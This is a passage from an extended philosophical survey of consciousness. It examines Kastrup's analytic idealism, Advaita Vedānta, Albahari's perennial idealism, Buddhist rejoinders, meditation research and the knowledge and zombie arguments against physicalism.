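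The thoughts outside an alter can affect it at the boundary, and the alter experiences these effects as sights, sounds and smells. When you look at a mountain, some of the universal mind's thoughts are affecting you, and the mountain is how they appear to you. When you look at a friend, or at a scan of their brain, you see what another alter's inner life looks like from outside. According to Kastrup, this is why brain activity matches experience so closely, even though the brain does not produce experience. Everyone sees the same mountain because the same thoughts surround everyone, and nobody can wish it away because those thoughts lie outside every alter.

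Kastrup draws on Hoffman to explain why a mountain doesn't look like a thought. He also cites work by Karl Friston and colleagues, who argued mathematically that a creature whose inner states perfectly mirrored its surroundings could not maintain its internal order for long. Creatures therefore have to represent their surroundings in a compressed code, and Kastrup suggests that colours and sounds are our version of that code.

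In Kastrup's theory, every living organism, even an amoeba, is an alter and therefore conscious, but rocks, cars and robots are not. He takes metabolism to be what dissociation looks like from outside. He argues that the boundaries of inanimate objects are a matter of convenience. People can decide whether a handle counts as part of a mug, but they can't decide that a chair is part of their body, because they can't feel with it or move it just by intending to.

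Here Kastrup disagrees with most panpsychists, who reason that since a body consists of particles, a mind must consist of the experiences of particles. He compares this to watching someone on television and concluding that the person consists of pixels. The reply is good if bodies are only images, but panpsychists don't accept that they are.

Kastrup says that idealists escape the hard problem because they never have to explain how experience arises from something that has none. Pohlmann (2024), in *Analytic Nondualism*, considers this the main insight to take from him. A world appearing within a mind is less puzzling than a mind arising in a world of matter, and dreams give people some idea of what the first would involve. It is harder to explain why there seem to be many minds, which Kastrup's doctoral dissertation, *Analytic Idealism* (2019), calls the key challenge.

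### What dissociative identity disorder shows

In dissociative identity disorder, once known as multiple personality disorder, a patient seems to have several distinct personalities, often with gaps in memory between them. Psychiatrists recognise the diagnosis but disagree about how far trauma causes it and how far therapists and popular culture shape it. Kastrup relies on the disorder because it seems to be a real case of one mind becoming many.

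His most striking example comes from a 2015 report by Hans Strasburger and Bruno Waldvogel on a single German patient. Doctors had diagnosed her as blind from brain damage, but after 15 years she regained her sight during psychotherapy. At first she could see in only some of her personality states. The researchers showed her visual patterns and recorded the electrical response that usually appears over the back of the brain. The response was normal in the sighted states and missing in the blind ones, and she could switch between these states within seconds.

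Kastrup describes this as evidence of the "literally blinding power" of dissociation. It suggests that the patient was not simply pretending, though some people can weaken this electrical response on purpose by letting their eyes go out of focus. But Kastrup's theory requires billions of alters to be conscious at the same time, each unaware of what the others feel. This case is not an example of that, because the patient's blind and sighted states alternated.

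He relies on case histories as evidence for simultaneous consciousness. The psychologist Morton Prince described a patient he called Miss Beauchamp, one of whose personalities claimed to stay awake and active while another was in control. The philosopher Stephen Braude has collected cases in which alters seem to struggle over the body or play tricks on each other. These accounts are suggestive, but they depend on what patients said afterwards, and a person can sincerely but wrongly remember having been present.

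Kastrup also cites a small 2014 brain-imaging study by Yolanda Schlumpf and colleagues, who compared patients with actors asked to imitate the disorder. The two groups had different patterns of blood flow in the brain, which is good evidence that the patients were not just acting. Kastrup concludes that dissociation has a recognisable outward appearance, and he suggests that living bodies are the outward appearance of dissociation on a cosmic scale. But physicalists would expect the same result, because they hold that a difference in mental state is a difference in the brain, so the study doesn't favour idealism.

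Some experiments suggest that alters are less separate than they seem. In 2003 Rafaële Huntjens and colleagues tested patients with dissociative identity disorder who learned words in one personality state and said in another that they had no memory of them. On objective tests, the patients remembered the words about as well as people without the disorder. The results are easier to explain if each patient is one person with unusual access to their own memories than if two people share a body.

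The two interpretations have very different consequences for Kastrup. In 2018 he wrote that different alters are different subjects, though he also called their separation an illusion. If they are different subjects, the disorder would be a real example of one subject becoming several, but it would not explain how this happens. Critics could still use their argument against panpsychists, that one can conceive of the universal mind having all its experiences without any smaller subject existing.

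In 2020 Kastrup wrote that there was only ever one subject and that the others are illusory. Chalmers says people commonly interpret dissociative identity disorder as one fragmented subject, and he thinks this is the more promising option for an idealist. If this is true of the universe, you are the same subject as everyone else. When a stranger has a toothache, you would be feeling it too, but you couldn't notice it from your part of the mind. Chalmers considers this coherent but points out that it would make ordinary people almost completely ignorant of their own consciousness. He also notes that the universe shows no obvious sign of the mental processes that break down in a patient with the disorder.

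Calling the separation an illusion doesn't remove the decombination problem either, because a person's point of view is still limited even if they are wrong to think they are a separate being. Kastrup's model of dots and lines explains why one thought doesn't lead to another, but not why two simultaneous thoughts in the same mind are not felt together.

### Is one mind simpler than a physical world?

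Analytic idealism and physicalism each need only one basic kind of thing, so counting basic kinds gives no reason to prefer either. Kastrup's main objection to physicalism is that it can't account for experience. If he is right, that is enough to reject physicalism without appealing to simplicity.

The two views also seem to need about the same amount of detail. The universal mind has to produce the appearance of electrons with exactly the right charge and of galaxies in the right places. Kastrup says idealists can apply all the mathematics of physics to the universal mind without losing predictive power. This guarantees that idealism fits the evidence, but it also means that the universal mind has at least as much structure as the physical world it replaces, and that idealists have no simpler explanation of why the laws of nature are as they are. Carrier complains that views like this don't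 naturally fit what we observe and that their defenders have to "gerrymander" them until they do.

Chalmers poses a dilemma for idealists. If the universal mind has only the structure that physicists describe, it seems to do very little thinking, valuing or reasoning, and it is hard to see why anyone should call it a mind. If it has a richer mental life, idealists must believe in a great deal that nothing in physics indicates and that may make no difference to anything we observe. Chalmers suggests that a richer mind might have physics-like thoughts because it is a vastly intelligent being that imagines universes to find out what would happen in them. Our universe might then be a minor part of what it thinks about.

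Kastrup (2018), in *Response to Peter Hankins*, leans toward the sparser option for the time before life began. He imagines that the universal mind's first thoughts were mathematical and accompanied by an aesthetic feeling about symmetry. This makes the match with physics less surprising, but he presents it as speculation.

Idealism has some advantages over panpsychism. Panpsychists who believe in conscious particles have trouble saying what distance could be if everything basic is experience, because nobody knows of an experience that relates one subject to another in the right way. Such relations are familiar within a single mind, where one patch of colour can be to the left of another in the visual field. A single universal mind also fits well with the idea that the universe is one entangled system. For these reasons Chalmers thinks a universal mind is the most promising form of idealism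 and about as promising as any form of panpsychism. He doesn't find it plausible, but he says the same of every other position on the mind–body problem.

### The exchange between Goff and Kastrup

Philip Goff and Kastrup debated their views at the online HowTheLightGetsIn festival in 2020 and continued in a series of essays. They agree that consciousness is fundamental. In *A conscious universe*, Goff (2020) says the main difference is that idealists think there is a deeper reality beneath the physical world, while panpsychists do not.

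Kastrup objected that physicists have replaced particles with fields. Goff answered that panpsychists don't have to believe in conscious particles, and that some particle-based interpretations of physics are still workable. He had defended cosmopsychism in his first book and was developing a form of it again. His answer meets the objection, but it brings him close to Kastrup and leaves him with the decombination problem too.

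Goff's own objection concerned Kastrup's account of perception, in which the universal mind's thoughts become colours and sounds when they reach us because this helped our ancestors survive. Goff pointed out that usefulness doesn't explain how the change happens, just as the usefulness of consciousness wouldn't explain how brains produce it. Kastrup (2020), in *Further reply to Philip Goff*, called the comparison nonsensical. He argued that physicalists have to explain how quantities produce qualities, whereas he only has to explain how one quality becomes another, which happens whenever fear makes someone's thoughts gloomy. He added that our sense organs are what the change looks like from outside, so biologists who explain how eyes evolved have already explained it.

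Kastrup is right that this gap is smaller than the hard problem, since there is experience on both sides of it, but it is still a gap. The connection between fear and gloomy thoughts is obvious, whereas no one has suggested what kind of thought would turn into the look of blue or the smell of petrol. Kastrup believes that someone could in principle deduce these qualities from the universal mind's feelings. His example, peaceful kindness giving rise to pleasant warmth and white light, sounds more like a metaphor than a deduction. Biologists' account of the eye doesn't help, because it was never meant to explain why blue looks the way it does.

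Goff also argued that Kastrup had no right to criticise panpsychists for failing to explain how minds combine unless he could explain how dissociation works. Kastrup replied in *The irony of Philip Goff's arguments* that philosophers ask for an explanation mainly to find out whether something is possible. He argued that we already know dissociation happens, whereas nobody has ever met two people who merged into one mind.

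Doctors have observed patients who behave and feel as if they were several people. They have not observed one subject dividing into several simultaneous ones, which would have made this a strong reply. By 2020 Kastrup described these cases as one mind with a false belief about itself. To get from there to a universe with billions of apparent subjects, he needs the explanation that Goff asked for. But Goff is in no better position, because he had appealed to basic laws that combine minds, and there is no direct evidence for them.

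Kastrup and Goff also debated a side issue, whether physicalism implies that experiences have no effects. Kastrup said that it does, because physicists' equations contain only quantities. Goff answered in *Response to Bernardo Kastrup* (Conscience and Consciousness, 2020) that if a pain is identical to a brain state, it has all the effects that the brain state has. Kastrup called this a word game, but Goff's conclusion follows if pains are brain states, as physicalists hold. Someone who finds that identity unbelievable has a reason to reject physicalism, but this doesn't show that physicalists must believe pains have no effects.

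### Christof Koch's change of mind

In 2026 analytic idealism gained a prominent sympathiser in Christof Koch of the Allen Institute in Seattle, who has spent decades looking for the brain activity that accompanies consciousness. In 1998 he bet Chalmers that researchers would find its neural mechanism within 25 years, and he conceded in 2023. At a symposium in Porto in April 2026, he questioned the assumption that the brain produces consciousness. The Bial Foundation's *Consciousness* (2026) announced the symposium as a critical look at the limits of materialism. Koch then set out his views in an unpublished essay that he shared with the website ScienceAlert.

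Öz (2026), in *What if The Brain Doesn't Create Consciousness?*, reports that Koch has turned to analytic idealism and now sees the brain more as a filter of experience than as its source. He accepts that injury, anaesthesia and electrical stimulation can change or abolish awareness. His main reason for this shift is the hard problem. He argues that nothing in science explains how a brain can love or hope. Neuroscience News adds that in Porto he also pointed to near-death experiences and to people with dementia who suddenly become lucid shortly before they die.

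The hard problem gives Koch a reason to look beyond physicalism, but dualists and panpsychists start from it too, so it can't explain why he chooses idealism. He also mentions that physicists have repeatedly had to revise their picture of reality, which is a reason to keep an open mind about all these views. He does not claim that quantum physics explains consciousness.

An experience several years ago seems to have moved Koch most. He was sitting alone on a beach when the boundary between himself and the world dissolved, and he had a sense of a timeless, universal reality. In the essay he calls the experience "the most meaningful of my life" and says it "flipped my view of reality". He acknowledges that such experiences are subjective and doesn't offer his as scientific evidence, but he thinks a science of consciousness has to explain them. Physicalists can readily accept that. They would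 add that feeling one with the universe doesn't show that there is a universal mind, just as dreaming of flying doesn't show that people can fly. Koch could answer that his experience, unlike a dream, seemed more real than ordinary life. Contemplatives have long said the same about states in which the sense of being a separate self disappears.

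## Non-dual consciousness: awareness without a subject or an object

Advaita Vedānta, a school of Hindu philosophy, is the best-known attempt to build an account of reality around such states. "Advaita" means "not two". The school's most influential teacher, Śaṅkara, lived in India in about the eighth century. He wrote commentaries on scriptures called the Upaniṣads, the oldest of which were already more than a thousand years old.

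### Śaṅkara's one reality

In *Priority Cosmopsychism and the Advaita Vedānta*, Gasparri (2017) takes the core of the view from a verse traditionally credited to Śaṅkara, according to which "Brahman is alone true, and this world of plurality is an error" and the individual self is not different from Brahman. Brahman is pure consciousness, not a person who is conscious, and it has no parts, no qualities and no place in space or time. Advaitins use "Ātman" for what someone most deeply is, apart from their body, thoughts and personality, and hold that Ātman and Brahman are the same.

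Advaitins' favourite illustration is a traveller who sees a coiled rope at dusk and takes it for a snake. Just as the rope did not create a snake or turn into one, Brahman never creates the world or changes into it. Advaitins call the source of the error *māyā*, which they say conceals what is there, as the dusk hides the rope, and projects something else in its place.

Śaṅkara did not think the everyday world was nothing. Advaitins count something as real only if no later experience could overturn it. When a traveller mistakes a rope for a snake in the dark, the snake fails this test, because a lamp would reveal the rope. But the snake isn't unreal in the way a square circle is, because the traveller saw it and jumped. Advaitins call such things *mithyā*, neither real nor unreal, and they include tables, other people and even a personal God. In their view, someone who realises that they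 are Brahman is free of the error, as the traveller is free of fear after seeing the rope.

Pain is harder to dismiss as an illusion than an imagined snake. In 1994 the philosopher Stafford Betty objected that nobody has ever seemed to suffer without really suffering. Many philosophers raise the same objection to illusionism. Leidenhag (2021), in *Grounding Individuality in Illusion*, answers that Śaṅkara accepts that people feel their suffering and denies only that it belongs to ultimate reality. This answers the charge that Śaṅkara ignores suffering, but it doesn't explain how a pain that someone actually feels could turn out not to have been part of reality.

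### Why Advaita is not cosmopsychism

Gasparri argues that it is a mistake to compare Advaita to cosmopsychism, the view that the universe has a single mind, though the two sound similar and some cosmopsychists have made the comparison. Cosmopsychists usually start with a physical universe and say that it is conscious, whereas Advaitins think that there is ultimately no physical universe. Cosmopsychists also believe that human minds are real, though dependent on the larger one. Advaitins think it is a mistake to believe in separate minds at all.

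Gasparri suggests the name "absolute monopsychism" for the Advaitin position, which says that exactly one thing exists, a consciousness called Brahman. This is more extreme than Kastrup's idealism, because Kastrup's universal mind has thoughts and Brahman has none.

This changes the decombination problem. Because Advaitins don't believe there are many minds, they have to explain why there seem to be many, rather than how one mind could contain them. Their task resembles the illusionist's task of explaining why people seem to have phenomenal consciousness. Advaitins have traditionally offered two pictures. In one, a single moon appears as many moons in different pools of water. In the other, the space inside a jar seems separate from the space outside, though nothing moves when the jar breaks. But both pictures rely on something besides the one moon or the one space, namely the pools or the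 jar, and on someone who is fooled by the appearance. Gasparri concedes that the problem threatens the whole system and has no straightforward solution.

### Albahari's perennial idealism

The philosopher Miri Albahari (2019), in *Perennial Idealism*, has built a modern theory on Advaitin ideas. The name comes from Aldous Huxley's 1946 book *The Perennial Philosophy*, which claimed that mystics in many religions had discovered the same truth, that each person's inner nature is one with the ground of everything. Albahari treats this as a hypothesis and asks what the world would be like if it were true. Her case for taking it seriously goes roughly as follows:

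1. Panpsychists and cosmopsychists assume that basic consciousness belongs to a subject, which has a point of view.
2. Points of view are private, so small ones can't merge into a larger one and a large one can't contain smaller ones.
3. The combination and decombination problems about subjects therefore both come from the assumption in step 1.
4. If basic consciousness has no point of view, neither problem arises.
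5. Mystics report a consciousness with no point of view, so the idea is not just a device for escaping the problems.

Albahari defends step 2 against cosmopsychists in *Panpsychism and the Inner-Outer Gap Problem* (Albahari 2022). If the universe's experience included everyone's, as Goff has proposed, it would contain Fiona's terror of annihilation at death alongside Fred's elation at the prospect of heaven. Itay Shani agrees that this makes no sense. On his version, the universe shares its field of awareness with people but is not aware of what they experience, much as a person's visual field has a blind spot. Albahari replies that blind spots don't have experiences hidden inside them. If Lucy enjoys some chocolate and the universe is unaware of it, it is unclear what could make the enjoyment the universe's as well as Lucy's.

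The reply is fair, though cosmopsychists can point out that step 2 depends on a strict idea of privacy. Roelofs, for example, allows a whole to share the experiences of its parts. Albahari thinks it is ad hoc to loosen the idea of a subject just to solve these problems. She thinks it is better to keep that idea as it is and give up the assumption that consciousness needs a subject.

### Taking everything away

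A consciousness without a point of view may not be conceivable. Albahari tries to show that it is by imagining a "Cognisensory Deprivation Tank". An ordinary sensory deprivation tank removes most sights and sounds, but this one removes everything, one item at a time. It first removes sight, sound, touch, taste, smell and the feeling of where one's limbs are. It then removes every thought, memory, desire and emotion, including the faint background ones that make a person feel like someone in particular.

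Albahari suggests that awareness could remain as its contents are removed one by one. She describes this awareness, which she calls witness-consciousness, as dimly aware of its own presence while sights and thoughts come and go in it. Without sights or sounds there would be no sense of being in a space, and if nothing changed there would be no sense of time passing. Once the last of the contents disappeared, nothing would give the awareness a location or make it seem to be anyone's. It would have no object, and therefore no subject facing one.

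The argument depends on that last removal. A follower of Hume would say that nothing is left when the last perception goes, and Hegel thought that Hindu yogis' meditation would end in a loss of consciousness. Albahari admits that intuitions are unclear at this point. She claims only that the idea of awareness remaining, unlike that of a square circle, contains no obvious contradiction. She is probably right, but people can fail to see a contradiction because they have no clear idea of what they are imagining.

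Albahari also uses the tank to answer an objection from Daniel Stoljar, who compared her view to the Greek philosopher Thales's claim that everything comes from water. Most things are plainly not wet, but if Thales had replied that he meant "universal water", defined as whatever everything comes from, his theory would have become trivial. In her forthcoming chapter *Is Universal Consciousness Fit for Ground?*, Albahari answers that universal consciousness, unlike universal water, has something in common with the ordinary kind, because the awareness left in the tank is the same awareness that people have all the time. This answer works for readers who find in their own experience an awareness distinct from the things they are aware of. Many people look and find only the things, and Albahari herself says only that witness-consciousness "arguably" has a feel of its own.

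### Putting the world back

Albahari then reverses the experiment by letting sights, sounds and thoughts return. A point of view returns with them, because a headache or the look of a tree always appears to someone. On this theory, a subject is only a set of appearances together with the perspective they appear to, and neither comes first.

She adds that everything that appears to a subject is the outward appearance of other subjects. Of the things she sees from her desk, her husband is clearly a subject and a plant may be one. The bookshelf probably isn't, but it may be how a vast number of atom-sized subjects look to her, or how part of a conscious universe looks. She doesn't settle which things are subjects. When she leaves the room, the subjects she saw as a bookshelf still appear to one another, though not as a bookshelf, so she doesn't need God, as Berkeley did, to keep unseen objects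 in existence. She compares this to a honeycomb in which the walls of each cell are the outward appearances of other cells.

She hopes this avoids the combination problem. On her theory, a person's mind consists of how smaller things appear from outside, not of their experiences. Your thoughts might be the way many tiny subjects in your brain appear to you, while their own experiences stay private. The decombination problem is not supposed to arise either, because the underlying awareness has no point of view to divide.

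The theory avoids mixing points of view, but something like the combination problem remains. If appearances always come with a perspective, each thing the driver at the red light sees, feels or hears must appear to someone. It doesn't follow that they all appear to the same person, and the theory doesn't explain why these appearances share one perspective while a pedestrian's belong to another.

### The inner-outer gap

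Albahari's second complaint about panpsychists is that most of them believe in a physical world that exists independently of observers. Suppose Lucy is eating chocolate while a neuroscientist, Jim, examines her brain. Albahari argues that belief in such a world reopens the gap between mind and matter that panpsychists hoped to close:

1. The structures in Lucy's brain are there whether or not anyone looks, and anyone with the right equipment can find them.
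2. Panpsychists say that experience is what has these structures.
3. Lucy's experience is available only to Lucy.
4. It is a mystery how something available only to Lucy could have a structure that is out in the open for everyone.
5. If the structures belong to something other than experience, that thing is ordinary matter, and panpsychists are back with the problem they started with.

A panpsychist might say that Jim is looking at the wrong level, since the neurons he sees are the outsides of many tiny subjects, not of Lucy. But each tiny subject's experience is as private as Lucy's. Albahari also cites the trouble panpsychists have explaining distance.

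Albahari's solution is to place physical structure in the observer's experience. The folds and networks that Jim finds are patterns in what he sees. Lucy is their distant source, but they would not exist in that form without someone like Jim to see them.

Step 4 is open to question. The contents of a sealed parcel add to its weight even though nobody can see them. Panpsychists can likewise say that Lucy's experience affects Jim's instruments even though he can't have the experience. Albahari needs a similar connection, because she says Lucy's experience is disposed to appear to people like Jim as brain tissue. Lucy presumably has that disposition before Jim arrives, and it is hard to see how it differs from a structure that exists independently of him. The difficulty about distance is more serious, but it applies only to panpsychists who think the basic subjects are many and small.

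### If there is only one thing, why do there seem to be many?

Perennial idealism faces what Albahari calls the problem of the one and the many, which goes back to Parmenides in ancient Greece. The awareness underlying everything is supposed to have no divisions or limits. If you and other subjects really exist, the awareness is distinct from you, so it has a limit. If only the awareness exists, nobody has ever tasted chocolate or had a headache. Even "there seems to be a pain in me" would be false, because nothing would seem any way to anyone.

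Albahari's solution draws on the doctrine of non-creation, taught by the early Advaitin Gauḍapāda and by the twentieth-century sage Ramana Maharshi, who said that the world had never come into being. Suppose Jim dreams of a mountain. Nobody needs to explain how the mountain is connected to Jim's mind, because there is no mountain. Albahari proposes that Jim's experience of seeing the mountain, which most people would call real, has the same status as the mountain. The experience exists from Jim's perspective, as the mountain exists in the dream, and there is no further fact about whether it exists in itself.

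She argues that asking how subjects are related to the underlying awareness requires us to imagine looking at both from outside, but no such view is possible. A subject exists only from its own perspective and the perspectives of others, and the awareness contains no distinctions that would let anyone compare it with something else. She concludes that the question is confused and that claims about subjects are true only relative to subjects.

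The analogy does not easily support this view. A dream mountain can seem to exist without being real because somebody is really dreaming. If the dreaming is no more real than the mountain, we lose that explanation. The claim that there is no view from outside also sounds like a description from outside. In her forthcoming chapter, Albahari accepts that her arguments draw distinctions that do not ultimately hold, and she compares them to Wittgenstein's ladder, which the climber throws away after using it. She replies that waking up to the one reality would make these truths inapplicable, not false.

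This may be consistent, but it weakens her case against her rivals. She recommended perennial idealism because other views run into contradictions about boundaries between minds. If she can say that the troublesome boundary in her own view exists only from a limited perspective, a cosmopsychist can say the same about the boundary between the universe's mind and yours.

### Where does the illusion come from?

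Leidenhag raises a related objection against Śaṅkara. He agrees that Advaitins escape the combination and decombination problems by treating separate minds as part of an illusion. But they must then explain how the illusion fits into a reality that contains only Brahman, and Leidenhag finds all three of the usual explanations unsatisfactory.

The scholar T. M. P. Mahadevan says that māyā is beyond explanation. It can't be different from Brahman, because then there would be two things, and it can't be part of Brahman, because Brahman has no parts. Leidenhag asks how the existence of an illusion is consistent with Brahman's being all there is, not how the illusion arises, and calling it a mystery doesn't answer that question. Other Advaitins describe the world as divine play, something God does for joy. That might give a reason for the illusion, but it doesn't explain what the illusion is.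 The remaining proposal is that māyā belongs to the middle category of things that are neither real nor unreal. But māyā was meant to explain why there is anything in that category, so this proposal explains illusion by appealing to illusion.

Leidenhag sees one alternative in the philosopher Rāmānuja, who criticised Śaṅkara's system in about the eleventh century. Rāmānuja held that individual souls are real and depend on Brahman. His view does not require a cosmic illusion, but he has to explain how the many real minds are related to one larger consciousness, the problem Advaita seemed to have escaped.

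Leidenhag criticizes Śaṅkara, but Albahari's view has much the same difficulty. She treats the appearance of subjects within the awareness as a basic fact, and she thinks it is better than her rivals' basic facts because people can observe it. People can observe that sights and thoughts appear, but they can't observe them appearing out of something undivided. Ramana apparently couldn't either, since he said that nothing ever happens for someone who has awakened.

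Chalmers has raised another version of the worry with Albahari in conversation. It is hard to see how something with no structure could give the world its order. Albahari suggests thinking of the ground of everything as inexhaustible potential, as mystics often describe it. But a potential for this world, with its particular laws, sounds like a kind of structure.

### Buddhists who reject a universal consciousness

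Most Buddhist philosophers agree with Advaitins that the ordinary sense of self is a mistake and that meditation can remove it, but they don't think an eternal consciousness lies underneath. In an early Buddhist text, a monk named Sāti claims that the same consciousness passes from life to life. The Buddha rebukes him and compares consciousness to fire. People call a fire a log fire or a grass fire depending on what is burning, and there is no fire without fuel. Likewise, visual consciousness depends on eyes and visible things, and there is no consciousness without such conditions.

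The Yogācāra school, which Asaṅga and Vasubandhu developed in about the fourth or fifth century, comes closest to idealism. On the usual reading, its members hold that what seem to be external objects are appearances in consciousness, and that the division between subject and object is false. To explain memory and habit, they describe a "storehouse" beneath ordinary awareness, in which past actions leave seeds that ripen into later experiences. Unlike Brahman, this storehouse is separate for each being and always changing, because it is a stream of momentary events.

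The Madhyamaka school goes further. Its founder, Nāgārjuna, who probably lived in the second century, argued that nothing exists in its own right, because everything depends on its causes, its parts or how people conceive of it. Most of his followers apply this to consciousness as well, and think that an ultimate ground of reality, mental or physical, couldn't exist.

Śāntarakṣita, an eighth-century philosopher who combined the two schools, said the Upaniṣadic view made only a slight error, which was to claim that consciousness is eternal. If all awareness were one unchanging thing, he argued, colours, sounds and tastes would all be perceived at once, since the awareness of each would always be present. This is an early form of the problem of the one and the many. He also argued that if that awareness were always free of error, a meditator would have nothing to achieve.

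Albahari thinks the conflict is largely a misunderstanding. On her reading, the Buddha's discourses reject an eternal personal self, which Śaṅkara also rejected, and are compatible with an impersonal universal consciousness. Many scholars of Buddhism disagree, including the philosopher Evan Thompson. Whoever is right about the Buddha, Yogācāra and Madhyamaka philosophers clearly did reject such a consciousness, and their traditions had practised meditation for centuries. If their contemplatives reached the same state as the Advaitins, reaching it doesn't settle what exists. If they reached a different one, the perennial philosophy has no single experience to rest on.

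### Can an experience have no content?

In 1978 the philosopher Steven Katz argued that there are "NO pure (i.e. unmediated) experiences", because what people have learned always shapes what they experience. Jewish mystics have tended to report clinging closely to God, Christians a loving union with God, and Hindus identity with Brahman. Katz concluded that their years of training give them different experiences, not just different ways of describing the same one.

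Robert Forman led the opposition to Katz. He argued that learning can't shape the content of a state that has no content, and that many meditative techniques are ways of forgetting what one has learned. He gave an example from a long retreat in 1972, when someone knocked on his door while he was meditating alone. He heard the knock clearly, with no sense of waking up, and realised that for some time he had been awake without being aware of anything in particular.

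This kind of report is difficult to assess because Forman noticed the state only after it had ended. He might have been briefly unconscious, or he might have had a faint experience that he forgot at once. Indian philosophers argued about the same problem with dreamless sleep. Advaitins said that people wake up remembering that they slept peacefully and knew nothing, so they must have been conscious while asleep. Members of the rival Nyāya school answered that people don't remember this but infer it from feeling rested and having no memories of the night. Forman, too, could have been remembering a conscious state or inferring one from a gap in his memory.

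Albahari sides with Forman against Katz, who she thinks simply assumes that every experience has a subject and an object. But she doubts that Forman's state was free of both. He describes such states as fairly common, and she suspects they keep a faint background sense of self. She thinks truly objectless awareness probably requires a permanent change in the person's mind. This makes her hypothesis harder to test, because few people claim to have changed in this way and she can discount the reports of those who haven't.

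Her main example is Ramana. In 1896, when he was sixteen, a sudden fear of death led him to ask what in him could die. By his own account, his sense of being an individual vanished and never came back. Albahari stresses that he had not yet encountered the Advaitin tradition, and this would count against Katz. But the descriptions she quotes are much later, including a verse he wrote in about 1913 or 1914 and a passage from a 1945 letter. By then he had lived among Hindu texts and disciples for years, so his descriptions could easily have been shaped by them.

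### Surveying and scanning meditators

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who thinks nobody has ever had a self, has looked for evidence that depends less on a few famous people. In 2020 he and Alex Gamma ran an online survey in five languages about experiences of "pure awareness" in meditation. Participants marked points on a scale to answer 92 questions on topics such as time, effort, light, thoughts, bodily sensations and the sense of self. Of 3,627 responses, 1,403 were usable. The median age was 52, and about three-quarters of the participants meditated regularly, most often in the Vipassana or Zen traditions.

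The researchers then looked for groups of questions that people tended to answer in similar ways. They settled on twelve, with names such as "Wakeful Presence", "Luminosity", "Peace, Bliss and Silence" and "Emptiness and Non-egoic Self-awareness". Together the twelve accounted for 44% of the variation in the answers.

The survey shows that many people, not just a few saints, have experiences of this general kind. It gives less support to the idea that these experiences are all the same, since the answers varied a great deal and took twelve dimensions to describe. It also cannot settle the dispute between Katz and Forman, because the participants chose to take part in a study of pure awareness, 63% answered in German, and many had probably read similar books about meditation.

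Brain studies give some independent evidence that meditators are doing something unusual. One large brain network is more active when people deal with the outside world, and another when they think about themselves. Normally, one quietens as the other becomes active. In 2012 Zoran Josipovic and colleagues reported that this opposition weakened when experienced meditators practised non-dual awareness and strengthened when they concentrated on a single object. This fits the meditators' reports that the boundary between self and world fades during non-dual awareness.

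In 2020 Ulf Winter and colleagues published recordings from one meditator with more than 50,000 hours of practice, who reported a period of awareness without content while in a brain scanner. His brain's alpha waves dropped sharply and its slower theta waves increased. The researchers interpreted this as a state of attention that shuts out the senses and thought. In 2024 Melanie Boly and colleagues reported on long-term Zen and Tibetan Buddhist meditators who could reach "pure presence", a vivid awareness without objects, thoughts or a self. During this state, fast electrical activity was lower across much of the cortex than when their minds wandered. The slow waves typical of dreamless sleep were also much weaker than in sleepers. These meditators seem to have been wide awake with unusually low brain activity.

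The researchers had predicted this from integrated information theory, which holds that a nearly silent cortex can support experience as long as it is ready to respond. All these studies depend on what the meditators said afterwards, and a faint thought or a slight sense of self might not show up in a recording. Still, the results make it fairly plausible that people can be conscious with very little content and little or no sense of self.

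### From the experience to the world

If that is right, it supports one part of Albahari's theory, because her opponents can't simply assume that consciousness always feels as if it belongs to a subject. But an experience could lack any feeling of a subject and still belong to one, just as people absorbed in a film may forget themselves without ceasing to exist. Boly's recordings came from particular people's heads, and other people did not share their experiences.

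Albahari argues that if consciousness can conceivably be experienced as beyond space and time, then it can conceivably be beyond them, because consciousness is by nature something experienced. This doesn't follow for time, because an experience with no sense of time can still take time. A meditator may accurately report having had no sense of time passing during an experience that lasted twenty minutes by the clock.

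The certainty that mystics report is also weak evidence for their claims about reality. Albahari suggests that pure awareness would leave no room for doubt, because doubting requires a subject who questions an object. If so, the state would feel certain whether or not it revealed anything about the world. The same applies to Koch's experience on the beach, when he sensed a timeless reality.

Metzinger has proposed a physical explanation of these states. The brain has to keep track of how alert it is, and he suggests that pure awareness occurs when the brain represents its own wakefulness and almost nothing else. That would explain why the state seems bright, empty and impersonal. This is still a hypothesis and does not address the hard problem, but it gives physicalists a way to accept the meditators' descriptions in full.

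Albahari argues that a workable theory makes it more likely that mystics have discovered something, and that the agreement among mystics makes her theory more credible. She doesn't claim that the experience proves the theory, and she has warned against concluding from it that consciousness really is beyond space and time. It is reasonable to use the theory and the mystics' reports to support each other, but each also needs some independent support. The agreement is uncertain because Advaitins and Buddhists draw opposite conclusions from their practice, and the theory doesn't yet explain how an undivided awareness could come to look like a world.

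## Do gaps in explanation show that consciousness is not physical?

Dualists, panpsychists and most idealists start from the observation that knowing about the physical side of a brain, in however much detail, doesn't seem to be enough to work out what its owner's experience is like. Mørch calls this an epistemic gap, meaning a gap in what people can know or conceive. Three well-known arguments are meant to show that there is also an ontological gap, meaning a gap between the things themselves, because there is an epistemic one.

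### Mary, zombies and structure

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a brilliant scientist called Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour vision from black-and-white books. One day she leaves the room, sees a red rose, and seems to learn what it is like to see red. Philosophers call the argument based on this story the knowledge argument:

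1. Before she leaves the room, Mary knows every physical fact about seeing red.
2. When she sees the rose, she learns a new fact about seeing red.
3. So at least one fact about seeing red is not physical.

Nagel had already made a similar point about bats. But people can't echolocate, so perhaps only the limits of human imagination keep them from working out what it is like to be a bat. Jackson avoided this objection by choosing an experience that most people can have. Mary is also supposed to be a perfect reasoner, so she hasn't overlooked anything that follows from her books.

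Chalmers's argument concerns zombies, imagined beings who are physically identical to people but have no experience:

1. Zombies are conceivable.
2. If zombies are conceivable, they are possible.
3. If zombies are possible, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

"Possible" here means possible in principle, even if the laws of nature rule it out. Step 3 follows from what it means for one thing to constitute another. If marble of a certain shape constitutes a statue, there can't be marble of exactly that shape without the statue. Likewise, if brain processes constitute experience, there can't be exactly those processes without the experience. In the philosopher Saul Kripke's version of the point, if zombies are possible, God had more work to do after fixing all the physical facts.

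The argument would work with a much smaller difference than the one between you and a zombie, as Chalmers points out in *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism*. One example is a physical duplicate of you who briefly sees a slightly different shade at one point in the background.

The third argument tries to explain why Mary's books can't help her:

1. Physical descriptions state only how things are structured and what they do.
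2. From facts about structure and function, one can deduce only more facts about structure and function.
3. Facts about what experiences are like are not just facts about structure and function.
4. So nobody could deduce what experiences are like from a physical description.

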